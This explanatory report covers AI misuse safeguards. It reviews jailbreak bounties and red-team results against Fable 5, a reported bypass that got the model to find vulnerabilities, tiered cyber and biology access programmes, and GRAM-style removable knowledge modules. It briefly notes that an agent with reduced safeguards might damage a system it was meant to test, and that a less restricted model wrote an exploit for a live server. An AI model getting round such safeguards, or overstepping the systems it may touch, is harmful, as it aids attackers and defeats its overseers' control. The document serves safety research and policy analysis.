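Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran bug bounties that paid people to find jailbreaks. The public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, and Anthropic estimates the total effort at around 1,000 hours. Participants found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The launch announcement mentioned the 1,000 hours but left out this difference. The figures also average about 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick tries.

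A smaller private competition did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If future attempts were like these, the success rate would be below about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000) with 95% confidence. However, attackers can make far more than 2,000 attempts, and a method has to work only once before they can share it. Participants in both competitions also lacked API access, which ruled out the heavily automated attacks that a well-equipped criminal group might use.

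Anthropic's automated attacker had more freedom. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. This is the best evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were an improvement, because the same attacker faced all three models. However, Anthropic also trained the classifiers on attacks from internal automated testers, which may have prepared them unusually well for this attacker.

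The UK institute made the most progress against the launch version. Its testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about offensive hacking, and about two more days to extend it to some longer tasks, though they couldn't reliably complete a whole attack. They were still working on it when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute warned against using these times to compare the strength of the safeguards with that of other models', because its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test in a short period. Still, the result shows that skilled people could get past part of the system quickly.

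Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful questions it was asked, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is consistent with the institute's result, because a system can block every published technique and still be vulnerable to a new one.

Commercial testers, who mostly attacked the protected version of Opus 4.8, had mixed results. One firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Another team took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, then got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw. That success is more worrying than those on the simpler tasks because the models differ most in their ability to develop exploits.

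Together, these tests support Anthropic's description of jailbreaking Fable 5 as extremely difficult but not impossible, though less well for single questions than for long attacks.

### A bypass that weaker models could match

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government's response led Anthropic to suspend both models until 1 July.

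Anthropic responded by running the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers' requests fell within the classifiers' safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless, and did not draw on any ability unique to Mythos 5.

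If the purpose of falling back to a weaker model is to withhold only what weaker models can't do, then a bypass does harm only when it gives the attacker something those models would not. Anthropic is including this idea in a scale for rating jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them.

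Anthropic's comparison is convincing evidence about the results in the Amazon report but weaker evidence about the technique, since someone else might have used the same method to ask for more. Anthropic evidently didn't want to rely on the comparison alone. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in ordinary programming.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

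Anthropic has since changed both what it flags and where flagged requests go. In July it released Claude Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws but, Anthropic reports, still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, extended the same permission to all Fable 5.1 users. This makes sense because, in the tests, fallback withheld least in finding flaws.

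The company kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5. The company still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Flagged requests about biology, chemistry and AI development now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Some hacking requests made to Opus 5 and the later Opus 5.5, including requests to write exploits, also go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Neither model has a fallback for biology requests, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long research projects that Anthropic worries about most.

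A better second model makes false alarms less harmful to legitimate users, but it also gives more help to attackers whose requests the classifiers correctly flag. By keeping Opus 4.8 for hacking requests while Fable improves, Anthropic limits the help attackers can get, but each false alarm now sets a defender back more than it did in June. That trade-off is worthwhile only while attackers can't get equally good help elsewhere. If another company released a model as good as Mythos at writing exploits, without comparable safeguards, Anthropic's fallback would still slow down defenders but would do little to stop attackers.

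Anthropic kept the basic design in the release it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both names still refer to one underlying model. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they differ only in their safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

If the classifiers flag the antibody question, the vaccine developer and the attacker both get their answer from the weaker model, Opus 5, so fallback doesn't distinguish between them. The developer can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic now offers through two verification programmes to organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

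## The case for opening restricted capabilities to verified users

Advocates of access control want the provider to verify who is asking, so that the vaccine developer in the antibody example can get an answer that an attacker can't.

### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul proposes that providers rely on evidence about users that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a post at a research institution or a government certificate, and combine it with what a classifier detects in the conversation. The 2025 paper describes a high-level design, not a working system.

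The provider and a group of experts first divide a field into content categories, each with a risk rating. They can start from official schemes such as biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with a given pathogen. But those schemes mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too broad for controlling knowledge. Working with a dangerous pathogen requires knowing how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to operate specialised equipment. The experts would rate each kind of knowledge separately, according to how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes.

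Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this can work, since its schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. That is encouraging, but laboratory know-how is harder to define than a chemical precursor. Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may use only knowledge that legitimate work also needs.

Each category then gets a verification requirement. The paper illustrates this for biology:

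| Risk | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It gives investigators a record to follow, which may deter some people from misusing the model, but it doesn't show that a user is trustworthy. For the high-risk category, Wybitul would use the certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

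The third part is classification, in which the system checks output as the model produces it and decides whether it belongs to a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to build this. A provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions, which is robust because the models that shouldn't have the knowledge never contain it. However, five categories that open independently would require 2⁵ = 32 models. A provider could also concentrate each category's knowledge in its own module inside one model, which nobody had tested when Wybitul suggested it. The practical option is a classifier like Anthropic's, although one fast enough to check every answer may be less capable than the model it monitors and so miss some restricted content.

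Finally, if the classifier is confident that the output is restricted and the user lacks permission, the system refuses and tells the user which verification they need. In a borderline case, it might let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it. The system could also tighten the limits for users who repeatedly run into them.

Under this scheme, the antibody question falls in the high-risk category. A vaccine developer with a biosafety certificate on file gets the full answer, while an attacker without one is asked for it. Wybitul expects the scheme to help even when each of an attacker's questions looks innocent, because the category stays closed by default.

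### Verification where the alternative is refusal

Wybitul has a neat argument for starting with requests that a provider already refuses. If the provider asks for verification only in those cases, a user who doesn't want to go through it gets the same refusal as before, and a user who does can now get an answer. Users have gained an option and lost nothing. (Wybitul doesn't claim this for material that is freely available today. Moving that behind a check costs legitimate users something even if the system works perfectly.)

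But refusals exist to protect people other than the user. If a provider answers verified users instead of refusing everyone, some attackers may get the answers too. Wybitul replies that the provider can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers.

How strict that has to be depends on how much harm one attacker can do. Let *v* be the share of legitimate users who get verified and *w* the share of attackers who do. As before, *p* is the share of people asking who mean harm, *B* is the value of a full answer to a legitimate user, and *H* is the harm it allows an attacker to do. Opening the answer to verified users is better than refusing everyone if

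*w* ÷ *v* < ((1 − *p*) × *B*) ÷ (*p* × *H*)

In the earlier invented example, one person in a thousand was an attacker, *B* was 1 and *H* was 2,000. The right-hand side is then about 0.5, so verification is worthwhile if attackers are less than half as likely to get through as legitimate users. Almost any serious check should manage that. But if an attacker could do 2 million worth of harm, attackers would have to be about 2,000 times less likely to get through, and a check that stopped 99% of them would fall far short.

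Verification is also harder to justify if the alternative is a safe completion. In the same example, a partial answer was worth 0.4 to each legitimate user and allowed 100 units of harm. Verification then adds only the difference between the partial and the full answer, so the limit on *w* ÷ *v* drops from about 0.5 to about 0.32.

The attackers who get through are also likely to be more dangerous than average. An identity check might stop someone who is curious about malware, but a criminal group or an intelligence service has more patience and money, and can do more damage. Wybitul's assumption is therefore plausible for moderate risks but much less plausible for catastrophic ones.

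Users also face a risk, because the provider decides what it "would otherwise refuse". An access programme may make it easier to refuse the general public, since the provider can tell people who complain to apply for access. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative enough to block most cyber work. But a month earlier, Anthropic had opened vulnerability discovery to every Fable 5.1 user, so having a programme for verified users didn't stop it from relaxing the limits on everyone else.

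### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, the case for verified access holds even if some attackers eventually gain access too. Under a strategy called differential access, developers try to give defenders earlier or fuller access to advanced cyber capabilities than attackers get.

The argument assumes that restrictions only delay attackers, who can wait for open-weight models to catch up, steal a leading model or, if they are a well-resourced state, build one. Defenders who get a capability first can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it, but if a developer withholds it from everybody, defenders will meet the new attacks unprepared.

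Anthropic started Project Glasswing to get its models to trusted defenders before attackers can use AI at scale. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the same case for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also gives an example of what a head start can achieve. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security specialists, to study the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. OpenAI was still working with partners to fix them.

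That backlog matters because the value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If they fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they will have removed about 47% after six months (1 − 0.9⁶), but at 2% a month they will have removed only about 11%. Even then, a patch doesn't protect a company that hasn't installed it. A provider that measures its programme by the number of flaws found will therefore overestimate how much the programme has improved security.

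Differential access can range from open release to tight restriction, depending on how dangerous a capability is. Developers would release modest capabilities openly and promote them so that as many defenders as possible adopt them. They would vet users for more dangerous capabilities, and give only a few organisations access to abilities comparable to those of a state's hackers. They would also consider whether a defender can use a powerful model securely and whether its work protects many other people.

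Those two criteria can conflict. A small hospital may badly need protection but have no security team that could pass vetting. One solution is to give it the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Since August, customers of its Claude Security product have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme too, in which approved security companies can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products.

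This suits routine scanning and patching. It's much less useful to a researcher testing an unusual hypothesis, and the tiered programmes are mainly for such researchers.

### One vulnerability at different levels of access

OpenAI ran a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber before it introduced its present tiers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels: GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists.

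OpenAI gives the example of a flaw in popular website-building software that had been public since December 2025. A user asks for documentation and a proof of concept, which is a small program that demonstrates the flaw. A defender might want such a program to check that a repair works.

With an ordinary account, the system may block the conversation and show a notice that suggests rewording the request and links to the access programme, much as Wybitul recommended. Otherwise, the model gives a safe completion, declining to write the exploit but offering alternatives such as a tool to check whether software has the flaw and an explanation of how to fix it. A verified defender who sends the same request gets the proof of concept and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

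The safe alternative is a good answer for someone who only needs to know whether to install an update, but it leaves out the information that someone testing a repair needs most. Access control is also rather easy to justify in this example. After five months, capable attackers had probably worked out how to exploit the flaw, so refusing defenders did little to protect the public.

OpenAI illustrates the third level with a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live server at a named address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help the user check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a version for the live server and confirms that it works on the practice server.

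A request to test a server doesn't show that the server's owner agreed to the test. Verification can establish who the user is and that they work in security, but the same test is a crime without the owner's permission. OpenAI required users of GPT-5.5-Cyber to pass stronger checks, and it limited and monitored how they used the model. It acknowledges that widening access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

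### Standard, Blue and Red access in OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its current tiers in August as part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates on the leading models. OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests.

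Everyone starts with **standard** access, which is enough for reviewing and patching code. Daybreak **Blue** is for most professional defenders and covers work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Daybreak **Red** is for authorised security assessments and advanced vulnerability research. Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI reviews every application, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

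At the launch, OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as those involving chains of exploits or ways around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removed only one of the two layers of an allow-or-refuse policy. It switched off the separate system that screens requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused because of its training. OpenAI had to train another model to avoid those refusals. The test used the kind of requests that Red exists to serve, so Blue may still help with other requests. The test also didn't measure the quality of the answers.

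GPT-5.6-Cyber is not consistently better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol with Blue access did better on the harder ExploitBench under the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Red users mainly gained a model that would do more of what they asked.

A user's permissions depend on the model as well as the tier. At the end of November, OpenAI listed these combinations:

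| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
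| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gets a more capable model but goes back to the same refusals as everyone else. This fits differential access, because the organisations OpenAI has vetted most thoroughly get the strongest capabilities first. But it means Blue becomes less useful with each new model unless OpenAI later extends it. In August, Blue covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading general models. An independent researcher, who normally can't get Red, now has to choose between the newest model and fewer refusals.

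After approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and a user or program then has to turn it on for the request. Users do this in OpenAI's Codex app with a switch that is off by default, and developers using the API do it by naming the access programme in the request. A user who chooses Red and wants a cyber model has to select the model separately.

This is a direct application of least privilege. A security engineer might use the same account to analyse malware in the morning and draft a report in the afternoon, and only the first task needs reduced safeguards. A company may also use OpenAI's models in a product for its own customers, whom OpenAI hasn't vetted, and it must not use Daybreak for their requests. The switch makes this separation possible, though it doesn't show whether someone has turned it on for a good reason.

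The switch also limits the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its user's intentions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm this way as well as through misuse. For example, an agent might damage a system it was supposed to be testing, and verifying the user would not prevent that. OpenAI advises customers to run such work in isolated environments, specify which systems the agent may touch, and have risky actions reviewed separately before they happen.

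### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme originally had one level of access and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was reserved for members of Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it opens | Who may apply | Maximum users |
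|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks), exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

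Defense Access is open to corporate security teams, volunteer maintainers of open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Red Team Access is for testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive security work. They must provide evidence of this work, which for a firm might be an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.

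Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Even a company that runs a power grid has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Its target for reviewing applications is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it sets no target for Specialized Access.

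The user caps are strict. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the total, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the application can join. A cap of 75 reduces the number of accounts that someone could steal or misuse and makes it harder for a large company to give its whole engineering department access to exploit development, though it doesn't make any one user more trustworthy.

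Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that its users can't reach it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Most of these restrictions are easy to justify, since no honest tester needs to extort anyone. The restriction on denial of service is harder to justify, because companies sometimes pay testers to simulate such attacks to find out whether their systems would cope. Those testers can't use Claude for this, even with Specialized Access. Anthropic also warns that its models and classifiers may block some work that a tier permits.

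Anthropic's Defense Access lets an individual use the company's most capable model, Mythos 5.2, but only for defensive work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives an individual reduced refusals on older models and standard safeguards on the newest. Anthropic's tiers are closer to Wybitul's framework, in which verification determines what kinds of help a user can get, but they are much coarser. A tester who needs to develop an exploit for one web application gets the whole Red Team tier, including help with building offensive tools that the job may not require.

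OpenAI has finer control over when the permission applies. Administrators assign Anthropic's tiers to roles on enterprise plans and to workspaces in the developer console. On the smaller Team plan, a tier applies to everyone in the organisation. Anthropic advises companies to keep each tier in its own workspace or role and to give the highest tier only to people whose work the tier below still blocks.

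Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A security firm needs further permission to serve clients. Anthropic will consider services in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report, and defensive products that don't let customers direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, because nobody would have verified the people writing the prompts.

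### Trusted access for biology

Programmes for biologists are less developed, and the case for them rests mainly on the research that blanket restrictions would prevent. A short head start is worth less in biology than in software, because a company can remove a software vulnerability with a patch, while vaccines against a virus take time to develop, test and distribute.

There is some evidence that this research is valuable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations made and tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the field's usual rate of 10–15%. Anthropic doesn't compare this result with Opus 5, the model that handles blocked biology requests, so it doesn't show how much a biologist loses without access to Mythos.

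By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the biology programme it announced alongside Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. It was developing the programme with the US government. Biologists and chemists outside it still had to use Opus.

In September, Anthropic named this the Life Sciences Verification Program and described it a little more cautiously than in June, when it had planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards. Participants would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, which suggests some biology safeguards would stay. All the others would remain in place. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the biology ones alone. A virologist in one programme and a penetration tester in the other can therefore use the same underlying model with different capabilities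 restricted. Someone who steals the virologist's account doesn't also get help writing exploits.

OpenAI offers biologists a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, which specialises in life sciences research. OpenAI at first limited it to a preview for selected institutions, but since 11 September eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The restriction doesn't cover OpenAI's life sciences plugin, which connects to more than 50 public databases and other resources. Anyone can use the plugin with the company's ordinary models, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind*.

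OpenAI is also building a programme to give selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it concedes that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. An institution can show inspectors its laboratory and procedures, which a scientist working alone usually can't. Neither company offers individual biologists anything like Defense Access or Daybreak Blue.

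## The case for storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts of the model

The access programmes described so far mostly do not change a model's weights, so a determined attacker can still reach the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* argues that controlling what the model knows would be a more robust protection.

### Filtering the training data

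The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training. Anthropic has tried this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Makers of specialised biology models use it too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) mentions Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

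Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a provider that wants to open subjects independently would need a separate model for each combination. The number of training runs doubles with each added subject, as it does for the separate models that Wybitul considered. Four subjects would take 16 runs, which no developer could afford for its largest models.

A developer could save money by training one filtered model and then teaching a copy the missing subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that this would be reasonably efficient for the developer, though quite expensive for an attacker. But the provider would have to run a separate model for each version, including those few people use.

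In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model a little more to make it worse at the unwanted subject. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge tends to come back.

### How GRAM works

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues published Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for producing all sixteen versions in one training run. They begin with an untrained Transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its layers contains a large block of artificial neurons. They add several small groups of neurons beside that block, one for each restricted subject. The virology neurons from all the layers form the virology module, and everything outside the modules is the core.

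A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and then adjusting its weights to make the prediction better. In ordinary training, every weight takes part in both steps. GRAM treats the steps separately, and uses the label on each batch of text to decide which weights take part in each:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module every time, core only some of the time |
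| General | Core, sometimes with one module chosen at random | All the weights that made the prediction |

The core helps to predict virology papers, so the module doesn't have to learn English from a small collection of them. But because the core learns from only some of those papers, most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. (The calculated adjustment to a weight is its gradient, and sending gradients only to chosen weights is gradient routing.)

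A module trained only on virology could disrupt the model's answers on other subjects when a provider switched it on. To prevent this, training on general text occasionally includes a randomly chosen module, so that the core and the modules learn to work together. Because the module is usually absent, the core also learns to work without it.

After training, the provider switches a subject off by deleting its neurons. The output of each layer is a sum:

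output = core + *m*₁ × virology + *m*₂ × cybersecurity + *m*₃ × nuclear physics + *m*₄ × specialised code

Each *m* is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not, so four modules give 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1, and found that the ability rose steadily as *m* increased, while performance on general text stayed the same. A provider could in principle grant part of an ability.

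GRAM builds on earlier versions of gradient routing, some of which wasted a lot of computing power. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment in removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original form of gradient routing produced a finished model only about as good as a lightly filtered model a fifth of the way through its training.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly, so a small difference late in training can represent a great deal of computing. They therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio, using an ordinary model trained on all the data as the baseline:

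compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to reach this loss ÷ training steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. If a GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 4.27, its compute ratio for virology is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. A perfect method would score at least 1 on general text and permitted subjects, and 0 on removed ones.

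A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the ability is gone. In this invented example, the loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, and a model halfway through training may already have learned most of the virology it will ever learn.

### Children's stories

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a very small model, with 26 million parameters (individual weights), on two million computer-generated children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions each had their own module. For comparison, the researchers also trained five models on filtered data, one without any of these four topics and four that each included only one of them.

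GRAM closely matched the filtered models. Its compute ratio for alien stories was 0.99 with the alien module and 0.69 without it, and the filtered models scored the same. The researchers also asked the models to continue a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. He met a small alien in the version written with the module and saw tiny robots working in the fields in the version written without it.

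Some topics were much harder to remove than others. With all four modules off, the ratio was 0.61 for deadlines but 0.90 for bygone eras. Bygone eras were also hard to remove by filtering, so the difficulty probably comes from the stories themselves. A model can learn most of what it needs for a story about the past from stories about other things.

The researchers also used the stories to test GRAM's settings. When the modules were never active during training on general stories, switching one on lowered the core's ratio on those stories from 0.98 to 0.87. When modules were active for a moderate amount of that training, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. When a random module was always active, the core came to depend on it, and its ratio was only 0.79 without one.

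The results also depend on how often the core learns from restricted text. Letting it learn every time raised the ratio for permitted topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer using GRAM therefore still has to choose between a better model and more complete removal of restricted knowledge.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

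The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each of the four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens, mostly from research papers. Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stood in for specialised code.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with two methods that need less compute. One uses low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to a finished model. The researchers trained a base model on filtered data, froze it, and trained one adapter for each restricted subject. The other is an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text.

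They then gave every model about half a million tokens of further training on each removed subject, to see how much of the ability came back. Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Permitted subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
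| Filtering with adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| Unlearning | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Unlearning mostly hid the knowledge of a subject, and a small amount of retraining brought it back, as the last column shows. In the other columns, unlearning looks like the best removal method. GRAM removed knowledge almost as well as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute.

GRAM's lead over filtering on permitted subjects is less impressive than it looks. Each filtered model trained on at most one of the restricted subjects, while GRAM trained on all four, and the researchers think that learning one subject helped with another. They also trained GRAM on restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, to make up for a weakness in their implementation.

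Adapters did slightly better than GRAM on everything except general text. Roland and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that their method preserved capabilities better than adapters, but in the final paper they treat the two as about equal in this experiment. They also warn that the small amount of restricted data may have favoured adapters, which have limited capacity to learn.

GRAM outperformed the adapters in two further tests. In the first, the researchers switched on all four modules together, which they had never done in training. GRAM's ratio for virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 when virology was the only module present, and its ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. With all four adapters on, virology scored 0.78 and general text 0.76. A provider can offer all sixteen configurations only if the modules work in combination, but the published results cover just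 six: no modules, each module alone, and all four.

The second test examined missing labels. GRAM relies on labels that show which texts are about virology, and no developer can label a whole training set perfectly. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the core still learned the restricted subjects, and both methods scored about 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and scored 0.60. Retraining raised its score to 0.76, which was still below the others.

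The researchers suspect that a module already specialised in virology picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This is probably the best reason to prefer GRAM to adapters. But they chose the missing labels at random. A real labelling system would be more likely to miss the same kinds of document consistently, such as discussions of viruses in farming magazines, so the module would have few labelled examples of them to learn from.

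### Larger models

To find out whether GRAM works better or worse as models grow, Roland and colleagues trained seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. These are the compute ratios for the other three subjects when only virology was permitted:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after retraining | GRAM, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
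| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

Both methods removed knowledge more effectively in larger models, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that a small model gets most of its ability in any subject from general language, which filtering doesn't remove, and that a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so removal reduces its ability there more.

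The improvement in resistance to retraining is harder to interpret because the attacker's sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. The sample was equal to about a fifth of the text the smallest model would have seen on each subject, but about 0.2% for the largest model. An attacker who collected more text for a larger model would do better than the table implies.

The ratios are also relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the subjects they are supposed not to know. A large enough model could therefore know enough to be dangerous even if its ratio was low.

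The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they changed part of GRAM's training procedure at 5 billion parameters. That change raised GRAM's score on permitted virology to 1.506, which they regard as an anomaly. Even 5 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

### Instruction tuning and real tests

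All of these results come from models that had only learned to predict text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation. A compute ratio also doesn't show whether someone could use the model to plan an experiment or find a software flaw.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps with a related method called REX. Unlike GRAM, REX works on models that have already finished their main training. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many groups of neurons (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

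REX copies the experts that are much more active on dangerous text than on ordinary text. It then trains the copies on dangerous text and the originals on general text, and trains the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and uses light unlearning to clean up the dangerous knowledge that remains.

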